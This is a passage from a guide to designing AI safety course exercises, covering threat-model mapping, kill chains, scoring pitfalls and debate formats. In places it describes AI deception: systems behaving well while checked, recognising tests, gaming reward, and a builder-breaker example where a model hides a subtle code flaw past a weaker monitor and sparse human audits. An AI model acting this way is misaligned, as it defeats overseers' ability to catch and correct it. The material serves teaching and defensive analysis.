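4. *Score how much it would help there*, from 0 (the step happens as before) to 3 (the step almost never happens), and give a reason.
5. *Look for steps that no agenda covers.*

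BlueDot Impact's December 2024 planning note, *How to construct a good AI safety plan*, contains a chain of events for bioterrorism that is short enough to practise on. In it, a radicalised person has an AI that is able and willing to help, uses it to plan an attack, gathers materials, makes a weapon and releases it. A pandemic grows and kills many people.

Data filtering and training the AI to refuse would both act at the start, and monitoring users' conversations might catch the planning. No alignment agenda acts on the last three steps, but companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and health agencies can look for outbreaks. A participant who finds a step that no agenda covers therefore has to check whether it is neglected or people outside AI research already work on it.

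The next step in BlueDot's note is to pool the interventions from all the chains and look for the smallest set that would significantly reduce every risk. This is a good last question for an advanced group because students can't answer it by praising each agenda in turn.

For the deception threat model from Ngo's curriculum, a finished map might look like this, with invented scores.

| Step | Agenda that would act here | Score | Reason |
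|---|---|---|---|
| The system picks up an unintended goal in training | Scalable oversight | 2 | Better feedback rewards fewer wrong goals, but a wrong goal could still fit all the feedback |
| It behaves well while developers check it | Interpretability | 3 | Developers could see the goal despite the good behaviour |
| Developers deploy it | None | – | A developer in a hurry may release it despite a warning |
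| It pursues the goal | Control | 2 | Monitoring and limited access stop most attempts, but perhaps not those of a far more capable system |

The scores here measure how much the agenda would help if the research succeeded. A participant who gives interpretability a 1 because she doubts the research will work is judging its chance of success, which belongs in the agenda's theory of change. Either meaning is workable, but scores can't be compared if participants use different ones, so whoever sets the exercise should choose one.

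Skipping the third step of the procedure and scoring each agenda against a whole threat saves time but hides overlap between agendas. If two agendas would each stop half of all dangerous systems, a quarter of the systems get past both when the agendas fail independently, but half get past when they fail on the same systems, and the second agenda then adds no protection. Interpretability and control may be fairly independent. Two methods of reading a model's reasoning are less likely to be, because a model that has learnt to hide its reasoning from one may well defeat the other. BlueDot Impact built its 2025 plan for new courses around "defence in depth", the use of several independent layers of protection, and participants will most easily forget that the layers need to be independent.

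### Chains to interrupt

Mapping exercises come in two common forms. One is a table with threats as rows and agendas as columns, which lets participants compare agendas across many threats at once. In the other, participants trace one threat from start to finish and look for points where someone could break the sequence. BlueDot calls this sequence a kill chain.

EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Kill chain* traces this military term to the Second World War, when it meant the process of choosing a target and attacking it. In 2011, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin adapted it to describe the stages of a computer intrusion, which defenders could then try to disrupt. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) applied the same reasoning to scams, harassment and election interference. Very different actors may follow the same steps, so a defence against one can work against others. Blocking a single step can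 disrupt at least part of an operation.

A public template from BlueDot Impact probably goes with the exercise "Break the kill chain". It has four phases:

- *Capability emergence.* Participants name the AI capability that the attack requires, how far today's systems are from it, and what warning signs would come first.
- *Access and weaponisation.* They say how the attacker gets the capability, for instance through an openly released model or stolen weights, and how long the preparation takes.
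- *Initial breach.* They identify the first system or person compromised, and whether anyone would notice.
- *Escalation cascade.* They explain how the damage spreads, list three defences that should work but don't, and say when it becomes unstoppable.

The request for three failed defences is the best part of the exercise. Most people can name a defence, and many will stop there. To explain why a defence fails, a participant has to think about what the attacker would do next, and she may find that her favourite agenda is one of the three.

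BlueDot Impact allows only 50 minutes for the exercise. Its *Unit 5* lists four readings for the preceding hour, "Building defences", covering AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. Scoring five agendas against all four threats would mean filling 20 cells at two and a half minutes each, which leaves no time to give reasons. It would be better for each participant to take one threat through its whole chain, and for the group to combine the results in the call.

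The four phases suit a pandemic or a cyberattack well, but they fit gradual disempowerment badly. In that threat model, people could slowly lose influence over their economy, culture and governments as AI takes over work that used to require them, without any sudden jump in AI capabilities. One person who completed BlueDot Impact's course in 2025 reports on a personal website that they did a full kill-chain analysis of this threat. They describe it as a slow loss of agency through decisions to delegate that each make sense locally, with no single catastrophe. The website doesn't give the steps of the analysis, so a course designer can't learn from it how the participant dealt with a threat that has no attacker.

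Filling in the template shows where it doesn't fit. The capability is easy to name: AI systems that do most intellectual work more cheaply than people. In the second phase, companies and governments buy these systems, and nobody weaponises them. The third phase has no first victim, and the nearest equivalent is the first industry in which companies have to hand their decisions to AI to compete. As for detection, everyone would notice and most would approve. The template fits again only in the fourth phase. Competition spreads the practice, and the point of no return might come when governments can fund and defend themselves without their citizens' labour, because they would then have much less reason to listen to those citizens.

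Breaking a link in this chain also has a downside. Collins (2026), who wrote *A gradual disempowerment reading list* after taking the AGI Strategy course, points out that research going back to 1954 has shown that statistical prediction is better than human judgement in some domains. Stopping people from delegating such decisions gives up those benefits, whereas stopping a bioterrorist involves no comparable loss.

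This threat also complicates the scoring. Alignment research wouldn't break this chain, because the AI systems in it already do what people intend. More trustworthy systems might even speed up the delegation. A participant who believes this should give the agenda a negative score for this threat, which she can't do on a scale that starts at 0. The work that would help most, such as measuring how much influence people have lost and finding ways to protect it, is missing from most lists of alignment agendas. A participant who looks for uncovered steps can find this important gap, provided that she hasn't already recast the threat as an attack.

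Security researchers know this danger. Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, argues that the Cyber Kill Chain shapes how people construct threats as well as how they respond to them. Adding the question "Who takes this step, and what do they gain by it?" to every phase of the template would let the same four phases cover both a terrorist and a finance director.

BlueDot Impact also uses kill chains to generate projects. At a five-day workshop in 2025, seven participants worked through threat models and produced six documents, each pairing a problem with a solution, on subjects including data-centre security and AI-assisted crisis simulations. Participants who need a project by the end of the week will favour steps in the chain that a small new organisation could interrupt. That is fine for an incubator, but it would distort judgements about which agenda matters most.

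### Whose categories to use

Participants can draw up the list of threats themselves, or the course can supply one, which is faster and makes answers comparable. The most useful recent list is in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which divides the risks into four areas.

| Area | Where the harm comes from | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
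| Misuse | A user who wants to cause it | Teaching models to refuse, removing dangerous capabilities, monitoring, restricting access, securing the weights, strengthening society's defences |
| Misalignment | An AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Better oversight and training, then access control and monitoring in case those fail, with support from interpretability |
| Mistakes | An AI system that doesn't realise it is causing harm | More capable systems, avoiding extreme stakes, automatic checks on actions, gradual deployment |
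| Structural risks | Incentives or culture, with no single agent at fault | New norms and institutions, often designed for one particular risk |

These definitions work well for a sorting task. If an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, that is a mistake. If it gives its overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong, that is misalignment. A misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its weights is harder to sort. Shah and colleagues count this as both misuse and misalignment, and say that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

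DeepMind's four areas are much less suitable for matching agendas to threats. Its researchers put pathways to harm in the same area when similar mitigations would address them, so a participant who matches monitoring to misuse has only recovered the principle used to define the areas. To make the task informative, a designer could keep the four areas but give participants only concrete cases, with the mitigations removed, or use a list of threats grouped by something else, such as the kind of damage done.

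Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the scope of their strategy because they think these are much less likely to cause severe harm, and they leave out structural risks because an AI developer can do little about them. Both choices are reasonable for a company's research plan. But a newcomer who sees many methods listed beside misuse and almost none beside structural risks could easily conclude that structural risks matter less, when the gap mainly reflects that an AI developer wrote the plan. Gradual disempowerment would be among the structural risks.

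*Clarifying AI X-Risk* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022) sorts published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe by their technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. The cause is either that developers rewarded the wrong behaviour, or that they rewarded the right behaviour and the system learnt the wrong goal anyway. The path can run through a single system seeking power or through many systems interacting. This scheme is very useful for choosing between alignment agendas, because better feedback helps much more with the first cause than with the second, but it leaves out deliberate misuse. BlueDot Impact's March 2024 course used a simpler version of the distinction between causes. According to its session plans, participants in one pair-teaching activity presented a real case of misalignment and said whether it was "outer" (the wrong objective) or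 "inner" (the wrong learnt goal).

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a worksheet for researchers to fill in about their own work. They name the hazards the work would reduce, directly or indirectly, and describe a future scenario in which it would matter. They also say whether the results depend on strong assumptions and whether the work would advance AI capabilities in general. The question about capabilities makes the worksheet a good supplement to a table that maps threat models to agendas, because it covers harm that an agenda might do. The paper lists eight hazards, including weaponisation, deception and enfeeblement, which is people's growing dependence on machines.

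These lists divide the same dangers into different numbers of rows, and none of them is wrong. Courses also change their rows. An earlier version of BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course listed power concentration, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and infrastructure collapse. The later outline lists only three threats, including biological misuse. If participants treated every row as equally important, biological threats would have gone from a quarter of the total to a third without anybody arguing that they had become more serious.

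The columns also differ between syllabuses. BlueDot Impact's 2025 course plan had five layers of defence and put interpretability under "detect". Its *Unit 4*, from the earlier version of AGI Strategy, has three layers and puts an introduction to interpretability under "constrain", along with readings on alignment, control and the security of model weights.

### How the rows can decide the ranking

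Here is a small table with invented scores. "Safeguards" means the refusals, filters and access limits that stop users from getting dangerous help.

| Threat | Interpretability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 3 | 1 |
| Misuse | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Safeguards score highest overall. Suppose another participant agrees with every score but, having read Kenton and colleagues, gives each technical cause of misalignment its own row.

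| Threat | Interpretability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from rewarding the wrong behaviour | 3 | 1 |
| Misalignment from a wrongly learnt goal | 3 | 1 |
| Misuse | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.67 |

Interpretability gets the higher score, even though the two participants agree on everything. A third participant who treats misalignment as one threat but splits misuse into biological and cyber attacks gets 1.0 for interpretability and 2.33 for safeguards.

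The ranking changed because a plain mean gives every row the same weight, so misalignment had half the total weight in the first table and two thirds in the second. If *w* is the weight on misalignment and 1 − *w* the weight on misuse, interpretability scores 3*w* and safeguards score *w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 − 2*w*. They tie when 3*w* = 3 − 2*w*, so *w* = 0.6. The participants' crux is therefore whether misalignment deserves more than 60% of the weight, which both of them answered without meaning to when they chose their rows.

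This can happen without any manipulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which traces six catastrophic risks from hazard to harm, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. That is sensible, since the two would unfold very differently. But if someone used the six risks as rows and averaged the scores, loss of control would get twice the weight of cyberattacks.

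BlueDot's own planning note has the same problem. The staff rated six approaches to writing a safety plan as high, medium or low on three criteria, but they split the criterion about the quality of the resulting plan into four columns, making six columns in all. They didn't calculate averages. If high counts as 2, medium as 1 and low as 0, working up from individual risks averages 1.0 across the six columns, and working down from broad categories averages 1.17. Weighting the three criteria equally reverses the order, because working down from broad categories drops to 0.83 while working up from individual risks stays at 1.0.

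If an agenda scores at least as high as its rival in every row, and the scores stay the same when rows are split, no choice of rows or weights can rank it below that rival. Participants should check for this before they average the scores. They won't find it in most interesting comparisons, but checking will show them which rows the ranking depends on.

### Experiments on lists and divisions

So far the scores have stayed fixed and only the arithmetic has changed. Experiments suggest that people's judgements shift as well.

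Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with six specific branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Those who saw the whole diagram put about 8 under "all other problems". A second group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Since the first group had put about 39 failures under those three, the second group should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put 14. A third group, whose diagram lacked the other three branches, put 23 there when the consistent answer was 61. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing. In a separate test, splitting one branch into two made people think it more important.

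Hirt and Castellan (1988) proposed a more charitable reading in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*. People may remember the missing causes but file them under a remaining branch, for example by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. This is only partly reassuring for mapping exercises, because a participant whose table has no row for gradual disempowerment may think of it but put it under misalignment, and then score it against agendas designed for deceptive systems.

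In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) asked people to assign probabilities to a complete set of possibilities, which was divided into categories in different ways. Estimates leaned towards equal probabilities for whatever categories people saw. Fox and Clemen attribute this to people starting with equal probabilities and adjusting too little. Greater knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

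Suppose a participant believes that misuse accounts for 40% of the danger, but her estimates fall halfway between her beliefs and equal shares. With two rows, misuse and misalignment, an equal share is 50%, so she gives misuse 45%. Splitting misalignment into two rows lowers an equal share to 33%, so she gives misuse about 37%, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

The basic findings have held up in later work, mostly with new materials rather than exact repeats. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found that hospitality professionals also underestimated missing branches. In *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) report the pull towards equal shares in prediction markets, where traders lose money if their probabilities are wrong. They found it both in a laboratory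 market and in a several-week field experiment on basketball and football results.

None of these experiments used AI threat models, and they concerned probabilities that had to add up to 100%. Scores for how much an agenda helps have no fixed total, so the evidence is most relevant to a course when participants say how likely or important each threat is. The effect is rather worrying there, because knowledge reduces it and people on an introductory course know little about the subject.

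### What reduces the problem

*Participants should fix the weights before scoring.* They divide 100 points among a few broad threats, and if they later split a threat, they split its points too. If misalignment and misuse start with 50 points each, two misalignment rows get 25 each, and the weighted means stay at 1.5 and 2.0 however finely someone divides the rows. This removes the arithmetic error, but splitting a threat can also affect how many points people give it in the first place. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) found that people gave more weight to an objective when it was broken down in more detail. Participants should therefore assign points while the threats are still broad, and before they know which agendas they will compare. They should also report the weight at which the ranking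 would change (60% in the example), which is more useful to someone who disagrees with them than the ranking itself.

A group that has sorted threats by DeepMind's areas could make a second table that sorts the same threats by the kind of damage, such as mass death, loss of political control or economic collapse. Both tables have to cover the same dangers, or the rankings may differ only because the dangers do. The exercise works best if different people make the second table without seeing the first. If the same agenda ranks first in both, the group has somewhat more reason to trust the result. If the order changes, the group learns that the ranking depends on how the threats are divided, but not which table to believe, because no division is neutral. Both tables will also omit any threat that nobody involved has thought of.

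The exercise can require a row for threats the list leaves out, but the row does little on its own. Participants in the car experiment had such a row and still assigned it 14 failures when 47 belonged there. A stricter version has participants write down at least two threats that belong in the row before they give it any points. Someone who has just read the DeepMind paper might write "the goals of a system drift after deployment", since Shah and colleagues leave goal drift to future work. Threats named this way are concrete enough to break into steps and score. The rest of the row can't be scored, because nobody can say how well interpretability would work against a danger nobody has described. A participant can still give the rest some weight, leave its cells blank, and see how large the weight would have to be before she stopped trusting the ranking.

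## Arguing for one agenda over another

An advocacy exercise requires participants to answer each other's reasons, whereas a table of scores can show them that they rank agendas differently without requiring this. Advocacy also carries a risk that mapping doesn't, because someone who spends an evening building a case for interpretability may become better at defending it, and more convinced of it, without becoming better at judging it.

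### Four formats

In a *free-choice essay*, each participant picks the agenda she thinks deserves more effort than a named rival and argues for it in about 800 words. She has to commit to a conclusion, and if she has already written out both agendas' theories of change, she has most of her material. But nobody replies to her essay, so she can choose the side for which her course supplied the best arguments and present the rival's case weakly. Deanna Kuhn, a psychologist who studies how people learn to argue, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Argue?* that students mostly do writing assignments by working out what the teacher wants and delivering it. This is harder if the participant must state the rival's best argument in terms its supporters would accept and name a finding that would make her switch.

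In an *assigned-side debate*, the facilitator draws lots for the sides, each team presents and rebuts, and a judge or a vote picks the winner. Nobody can choose the easier side, and participants have to find reasons for a position they may not hold. But they never have to say which agenda they actually think is better, and admitting that the other team has made a good point hurts a debater's chances of winning.

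*A structured controversy.* Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, describe a procedure for groups of four, which split into two pairs:

1. Each pair researches its assigned position and prepares the best case for it.
2. Each pair presents its case while the other listens and takes notes.
3. The pairs argue, asking for evidence and attacking weak reasoning.
4. They swap sides, and each presents the best case for the position it has just attacked.
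5. They drop both sides and write a joint report on what they now think.

Each student then takes an individual test on both positions. The main difference from a debate is that nobody gains by defeating the other pair. The group's last step is the most demanding, because four tired students can nearly always settle for agreeing that both agendas are important.

In a *builder-breaker exercise*, one person proposes a plan that she thinks has a decent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and another looks for a way it could fail. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, used a version of this exercise in 2021 to test ideas for getting a model to report the information it has. The breaker picks the part of the plan that looks weakest, rather than listing every conceivable problem, and fills in the details until she has a concrete scenario in which the plan fails. The builder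 then repairs the plan or abandons it.

Suppose the builder proposes that an older, weaker model, which the developer trusts, should read everything a new model does and block anything suspicious. The breaker imagines the new model writing software for the developer and hiding a flaw too subtle for the older model to recognise. The builder adds human experts who check a random 2% of the code. The breaker points out that one bad change would still escape the experts 98% of the time. So the builder restricts the new model to tasks in which a single flaw can't do serious damage. The plan is now safer but much less useful, and the two have found that control research depends on how much valuable work a developer can get from a model under such a restriction.

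The builder should propose a plan she believes in, because neither person learns much from the failure of a plan that both expected to fail. If the plan has picked up a dozen special conditions after several rounds, the builder should start again with another one. The exercise compares agendas only if the group runs it on two rival plans. Studies of learning from paired examples suggest that breaking the plans side by side may make it easier to see what their failures share. If both plans fail because a developer ignores a warning, that flaw is no reason to prefer either.

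### What BlueDot noticed in 2024

BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course, whose voting and pair-teaching activities appear in the first section, tried some elements of these formats. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that participants in the first cohorts to run each session probably agreed too much in the voting activities. BlueDot tried different statements over the week and still thought they could be more controversial. Any advocacy exercise faces this problem, because a cohort that has just read the same material may not include anyone who holds the other view.

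Participants particularly liked researching a topic and then explaining it to a partner, and said that having to teach someone gave them a reason to do the exercise properly. They occasionally complained about technical readings and unprepared partners. When groups discussed a proposal, asking how to improve it seemed more productive than asking only why it might be insufficient or whether it was any good. A facilitator who runs builder-breaker should therefore leave time for repairing the proposal, which is the easiest part to cut when a session runs late.

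These are an organiser's observations from surveys, interviews and session recordings. BlueDot didn't test different prompts on comparable cohorts, and "productive" is Jones's impression of the discussions.

### A 90-minute session

The following plan adapts the structured controversy to a cohort call. It spends less time on argument than the original and more on finding out what the disagreement is about.

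| Minutes | Activity | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Private ranking | Write down which agenda they favour and how confident they are, without showing anyone |
| 15 | Preparation | Work in pairs on the best case for one side |
| 10 | Presentations | Present for five minutes a side, while the others take notes |
| 15 | Swapped sides | Prepare briefly, then argue the other side, adding at least one argument that its first advocates missed |
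| 25 | Joint search for the crux | Drop the sides and look for the question that divides them |
| 10 | Private re-ranking | Answer the opening question again and give reasons |
| 10 | Debrief | Discuss what moved people, and whether it should have |

The timing is tight but realistic. Vollmer and two colleagues (2025) ran a similar procedure in 85 minutes with 116 students in 29 teams, and the teams kept to the timetable. They had 20 minutes to prepare, 20 for a first round of presentation and discussion, ten for more preparation, 20 for a second round, ten to reach a consensus and five to reflect. Students who found their team's discussion constructive also reported learning more, and this link was stronger among those who normally avoid conflict. A facilitator therefore needn't excuse such students from the discussion, though the students rated their own learning and the study had no comparison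 group.

Researchers are divided on whether alignment work on current models informs work on much more capable ones, so this is a good question for the session. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued that safety research needs access to the most capable models available. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects many alignment methods to stop working when systems rapidly become capable in many new domains.

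The facilitator can turn this into a choice between agendas. A funder can pay for one more research team for three years. The team could look for alignment failures in current models and try to fix them, or it could work on agent foundations. Participants write down the probability that the work on current models would reduce risk more.

The pair arguing for research on current models might say that far more capable systems will probably be trained in similar ways, and so may have some of the same failures, such as gaming their reward. Researchers on current models can often learn within months that an idea is wrong, which theorists rarely can. Even if a method eventually fails, researchers could see at what level of capability it starts to fail.

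The other pair might reply that people can still check much of what current models produce, and that many alignment methods rely on this. A far more capable system would do work that nobody can check, so the methods could fail just when people need them. Passing a test would also mean less if the system recognised tests and behaved well only during them. This pair might add that companies have commercial reasons to fix current models anyway. The facilitator should write down this last point separately, because it concerns what would happen without the extra team and may be the real source of disagreement.

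After the swap, each pair needs a new argument. The pair now defending research on current models could point out that some models already recognise when they are being tested, so researchers can study the problem today. The pair now defending theory could say that three years of work on one kind of model may be wasted if developers switch to another.

### Finding the crux

Participants are usually quick to suggest questions that divide them, but many of these turn out not to matter to the choice. A little arithmetic helps to sort them. Suppose that Ines gives the current-models team a 60% chance of being the better choice and Tom gives it 32%. Someone suggests that they disagree about whether alignment methods will keep working once people can no longer check a system's output. Call the claim that they will C, and the claim that the current-models team is the better choice M. Then

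P(M) = P(C) × P(M given C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(M given not C).

Here are the invented estimates behind their answers.

| | P(C) | P(M given C) | P(M given not C) | P(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Tom | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

C is a crux for both of them, because each would favour current models if it were true and theory if it were false. Their disagreement about C also accounts for most of the gap between their answers. If Tom adopted Ines's 50% for C, his answer would rise from 32% to 50%, closing 18 of the 28 points between them.

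Suppose someone suggests that the real issue is whether AGI will arrive before 2035. Ines would put the current-models team at 65% if it did and 55% if it didn't. She prefers that team either way, so the date isn't a crux for her, even if she and Tom disagree strongly about it.

With the crux in hand, the group looks for evidence that would bear on it. They could propose taking a method for detecting deception that researchers tuned only on older models, and applying it unchanged to newer and more capable ones. A sharp drop in detection would lower everyone's estimate of C. Success would be harder to interpret, because Tom could say that people were still able to check every model in the trial. A useful joint statement would record that difference:

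> We disagree mainly about whether alignment methods still work once people can't check the output. If a detector tuned on older models failed on newer ones, all four of us would put more weight on theory. If it worked on them, two of us would put more weight on work with current models, and the other two would hardly change their views.

This made-up statement is better than the compromise that both teams deserve funding, because a funder with money for only one team could use the statement to choose between them.

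### Whether advocates persuade themselves

The main worry about advocacy exercises is that they train persuasion rather than judgement. Debaters do come to believe the side they are given, at least a little. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, covering 19 motions. Organisers assigned the sides at random, and the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement would help one side or the other, and debaters could win money for accurate estimates. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British people surveyed saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area.

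The two sides held the same beliefs before the draw. After preparing, they were 7.2 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that suited its case, and 5.9 points apart on whether the teams proposing the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. These gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation, much smaller than the average of 0.87 standard deviations that Schwardmann and colleagues calculated for earlier laboratory experiments. Both sides shifted about equally, so a typical debater moved only three or four points.

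The effect is small compared with how far a good argument should move an open-minded person, but it persisted. An hour of debate didn't clearly narrow the gap, although debaters at the online tournaments finished with more arguments for the other side than they started with. On the second day of those tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80% of its post-debate size. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters distorted the facts roughly half as much as the others, but were just as overconfident in their side. Experienced judges predicted the effect, which suggests that warning participants about it won't be enough.

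In the session plan, participants also spend 15 minutes preparing one side, so a course should expect a similar effect. They then swap sides and rank the agendas again in private, which may correct for it.

The private re-ranking can't do much of this alone. Schwardmann and colleagues also asked for individual answers in surveys, and paid for accurate ones, but the debaters' beliefs still shifted. Privacy does remove the pressure to stay consistent in front of the group, but the re-ranking is mainly useful for letting the facilitator check whether people moved towards the side they argued first. A group of four is far too small for that check. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 130 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gap. A large course could reach that number by pooling its cohorts, if facilitators assigned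 the first side at random.

Swapping sides is more promising, because the debaters never had to argue the other side of the same motion. After preparing, they had on average almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. Preparing both cases should even out a participant's arguments, but much of the distortion might remain. Nobody seems to have measured whether swapping removes it.

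### What swapping adds

The closest evidence comes from research on constructive controversy, the structured procedure described above. Johnson and colleagues report average effect sizes from a meta-analysis, with the number of results behind each in brackets. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. "Seeking agreement" refers to groups that avoid disagreement and compromise quickly.

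| Outcome | Against seeking agreement | Against debate | Against working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement and quality of decisions | 0.68 (15) | 0.40 (6) | 0.87 (19) |
| Reasoning | 0.62 (2) | 1.35 (1) | 0.90 (15) |
| Perspective-taking | 0.91 (9) | 0.22 (2) | 0.86 (1) |
| Motivation | 0.75 (12) | 0.45 (5) | 0.71 (4) |

An effect of 0.40 means that the average student in a controversy did better than about 66% of the students in a debate, if scores are normally distributed. These are large effects for a change in classroom format. But David and Roger Johnson developed the procedure, recommend it to teachers and ran a 30-year research programme on it. One early experiment listed by their university, *Can conflict be constructive?* (1981), found that sixth graders who went through a controversy learnt and remembered more than those who sought agreement or studied alone. The Johnsons'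 review *Energizing Learning* (2009) also recommends the method, and Vollmer and his colleagues cite their 2009 meta-analysis, which found benefits on a similar range of outcomes. Independent replications would be more convincing than more summaries by the method's designers.

Other researchers support part of the case. *How Effective Is Peer Interaction in Facilitating Learning?* (Tenenbaum, Winstone and colleagues, 2020) combined 71 studies with 7,103 participants aged 4 to 18, and found that children learnt more when they worked with peers than in other conditions. This also means some of the advantage over working alone may come simply from talking to other students. The comparison with debate is therefore the most relevant to swapping, since debaters talk to each other too.

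The evidence on swapping sides is also the thinnest. The six results on achievement had a standard deviation of 0.43, so a rough 95% interval for their average runs from −0.05 to 0.85. The average for perspective-taking, where swapping would be expected to help most, is only 0.22, from two results. Johnson and colleagues report a spread of 0.42 for these two, which implies that one was slightly below zero and the other was at least 0.5. The figure of 1.35 for reasoning comes from a single result.

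The outcomes are also a problem, because the meta-analysis pools achievement with the quality of decisions. A student can score highly on a test of both positions by remembering both sets of arguments. In an alignment course, that student might be rehearsing two framings instead of one. The last two steps of the session, where participants have to say what would change their ranking, require something closer to evaluation.

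The strongest reply to the worry concerns whether the exercise has a winner. Johnson and colleagues report that people in competitive settings tend to reject both the opponent's ideas and the opponent, while those in cooperative settings listen more openly. Schwardmann and colleagues caution that debating tournaments are extremely competitive, and that their results may not apply where people are trying to reach agreement. A designer who wants participants to practise judging agendas should therefore be much more wary of a debate with a winner than of the session above. Even for that session, it is too early to claim that swapping cures self-persuasion.

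### Sincere and assigned disagreement

Assigning sides has another drawback, because it has people say things they don't believe. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues studied how this affects listeners. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives her account of an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Participants saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people, though the experimenters had written them all in advance. Two agreed with the participant on a low figure. The third either agreed too or argued for a high one. When he dissented, participants learnt either that this was his true opinion or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

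*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), which compares the same three conditions, reports that sincere dissent produced a greater proportion of original thoughts, more consideration of the opposite position and more attitude change. The devil's advocate led people to reinforce the view they already had. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then varied whether participants knew what the devil's advocate believed, and measured the quantity and quality of their solutions. Sincere dissent did better again. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth's explanation is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

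Other studies have found something similar. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop the groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. In *Contemplating the Opposition*, Iordanou and Kuhn studied 127 young adolescents and found that those who heard the opposing arguments from people known to hold them did better, and also wrote better essays on a topic they hadn't discussed.

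Assigned roles still help when group members already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), three-person groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option if members disagreed at the outset and one also played devil's advocate. Most of these experiments measured how people searched and thought, though, and a group can consider many original ideas and still choose the worse agenda.

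For the 90-minute session, this is a good reason to collect the first private rankings before the call. The facilitator can then put people who disagree in the same group of four and let each pair start with a side that at least one of its members holds. The pairs swap sides once everyone has heard the case from someone who believes it. This rules out random assignment, so the course can't also run the check for self-persuasion. Unless it has enough participants to make that check worthwhile, it should assign sides according to participants' real views.

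If the whole cohort agrees, as BlueDot's voters often did, there may be nobody to play this part. A short text or recording by a researcher who holds the missing view is probably better than a reluctant volunteer. For the example above, the group could read Soares before the call, and someone could write to a theorist with questions the reading doesn't answer.

### Practice over months

The best evidence that arguing improves reasoning on new subjects comes from much longer programmes. Kuhn and Crowell (2011), in *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking*, followed two cohorts at an urban middle school through a three-year programme of electronic dialogues on social issues. Comparison pupils did writing instead. Afterwards, the pupils who had argued with each other wrote better individual essays on new topics, even though the comparison pupils had practised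 a task much closer to the test. This kind of transfer matters for an alignment course, and the result counts against using the free-choice essay as the only advocacy exercise.

Shi, Matos and Kuhn found in *Dialog as a bridge to argumentive writing* that, after a single school year, sixth graders who took part connected evidence to claims better than pupils who hadn't. But writing a stronger essay isn't quite the same as judging someone else's argument. Goldstein, Crowell and Kuhn (2009) treated the two as separate enough to need a new test in *What Constitutes Skilled Argumentation and How Does it Develop?*, and gave it to pupils who had already become better at producing arguments.

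The pupils in these studies were much younger than the people who take alignment courses, and they practised for one to three years. The results don't imply that one 90-minute session will help adults argue better about an unfamiliar agenda. A six-week course could at least repeat the format every week with a different pair of agendas, which would give participants nine hours of practice. They would also need less explanation each time, leaving more time for the crux.

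## What research on comparison suggests participants will learn

The programmes that taught school pupils to argue better took one to three years, while most courses can spare an hour or two for a comparison exercise. Psychologists have run many experiments of about that length, in which people study two cases side by side and then try to apply what they learnt to a new one. *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) gives examples ranging from babies telling dogs from cats to business students learning to negotiate contracts. None of the experiments below used AI research agendas, and nearly all had a right answer that the experimenters knew.

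### Why two cases can teach more than one

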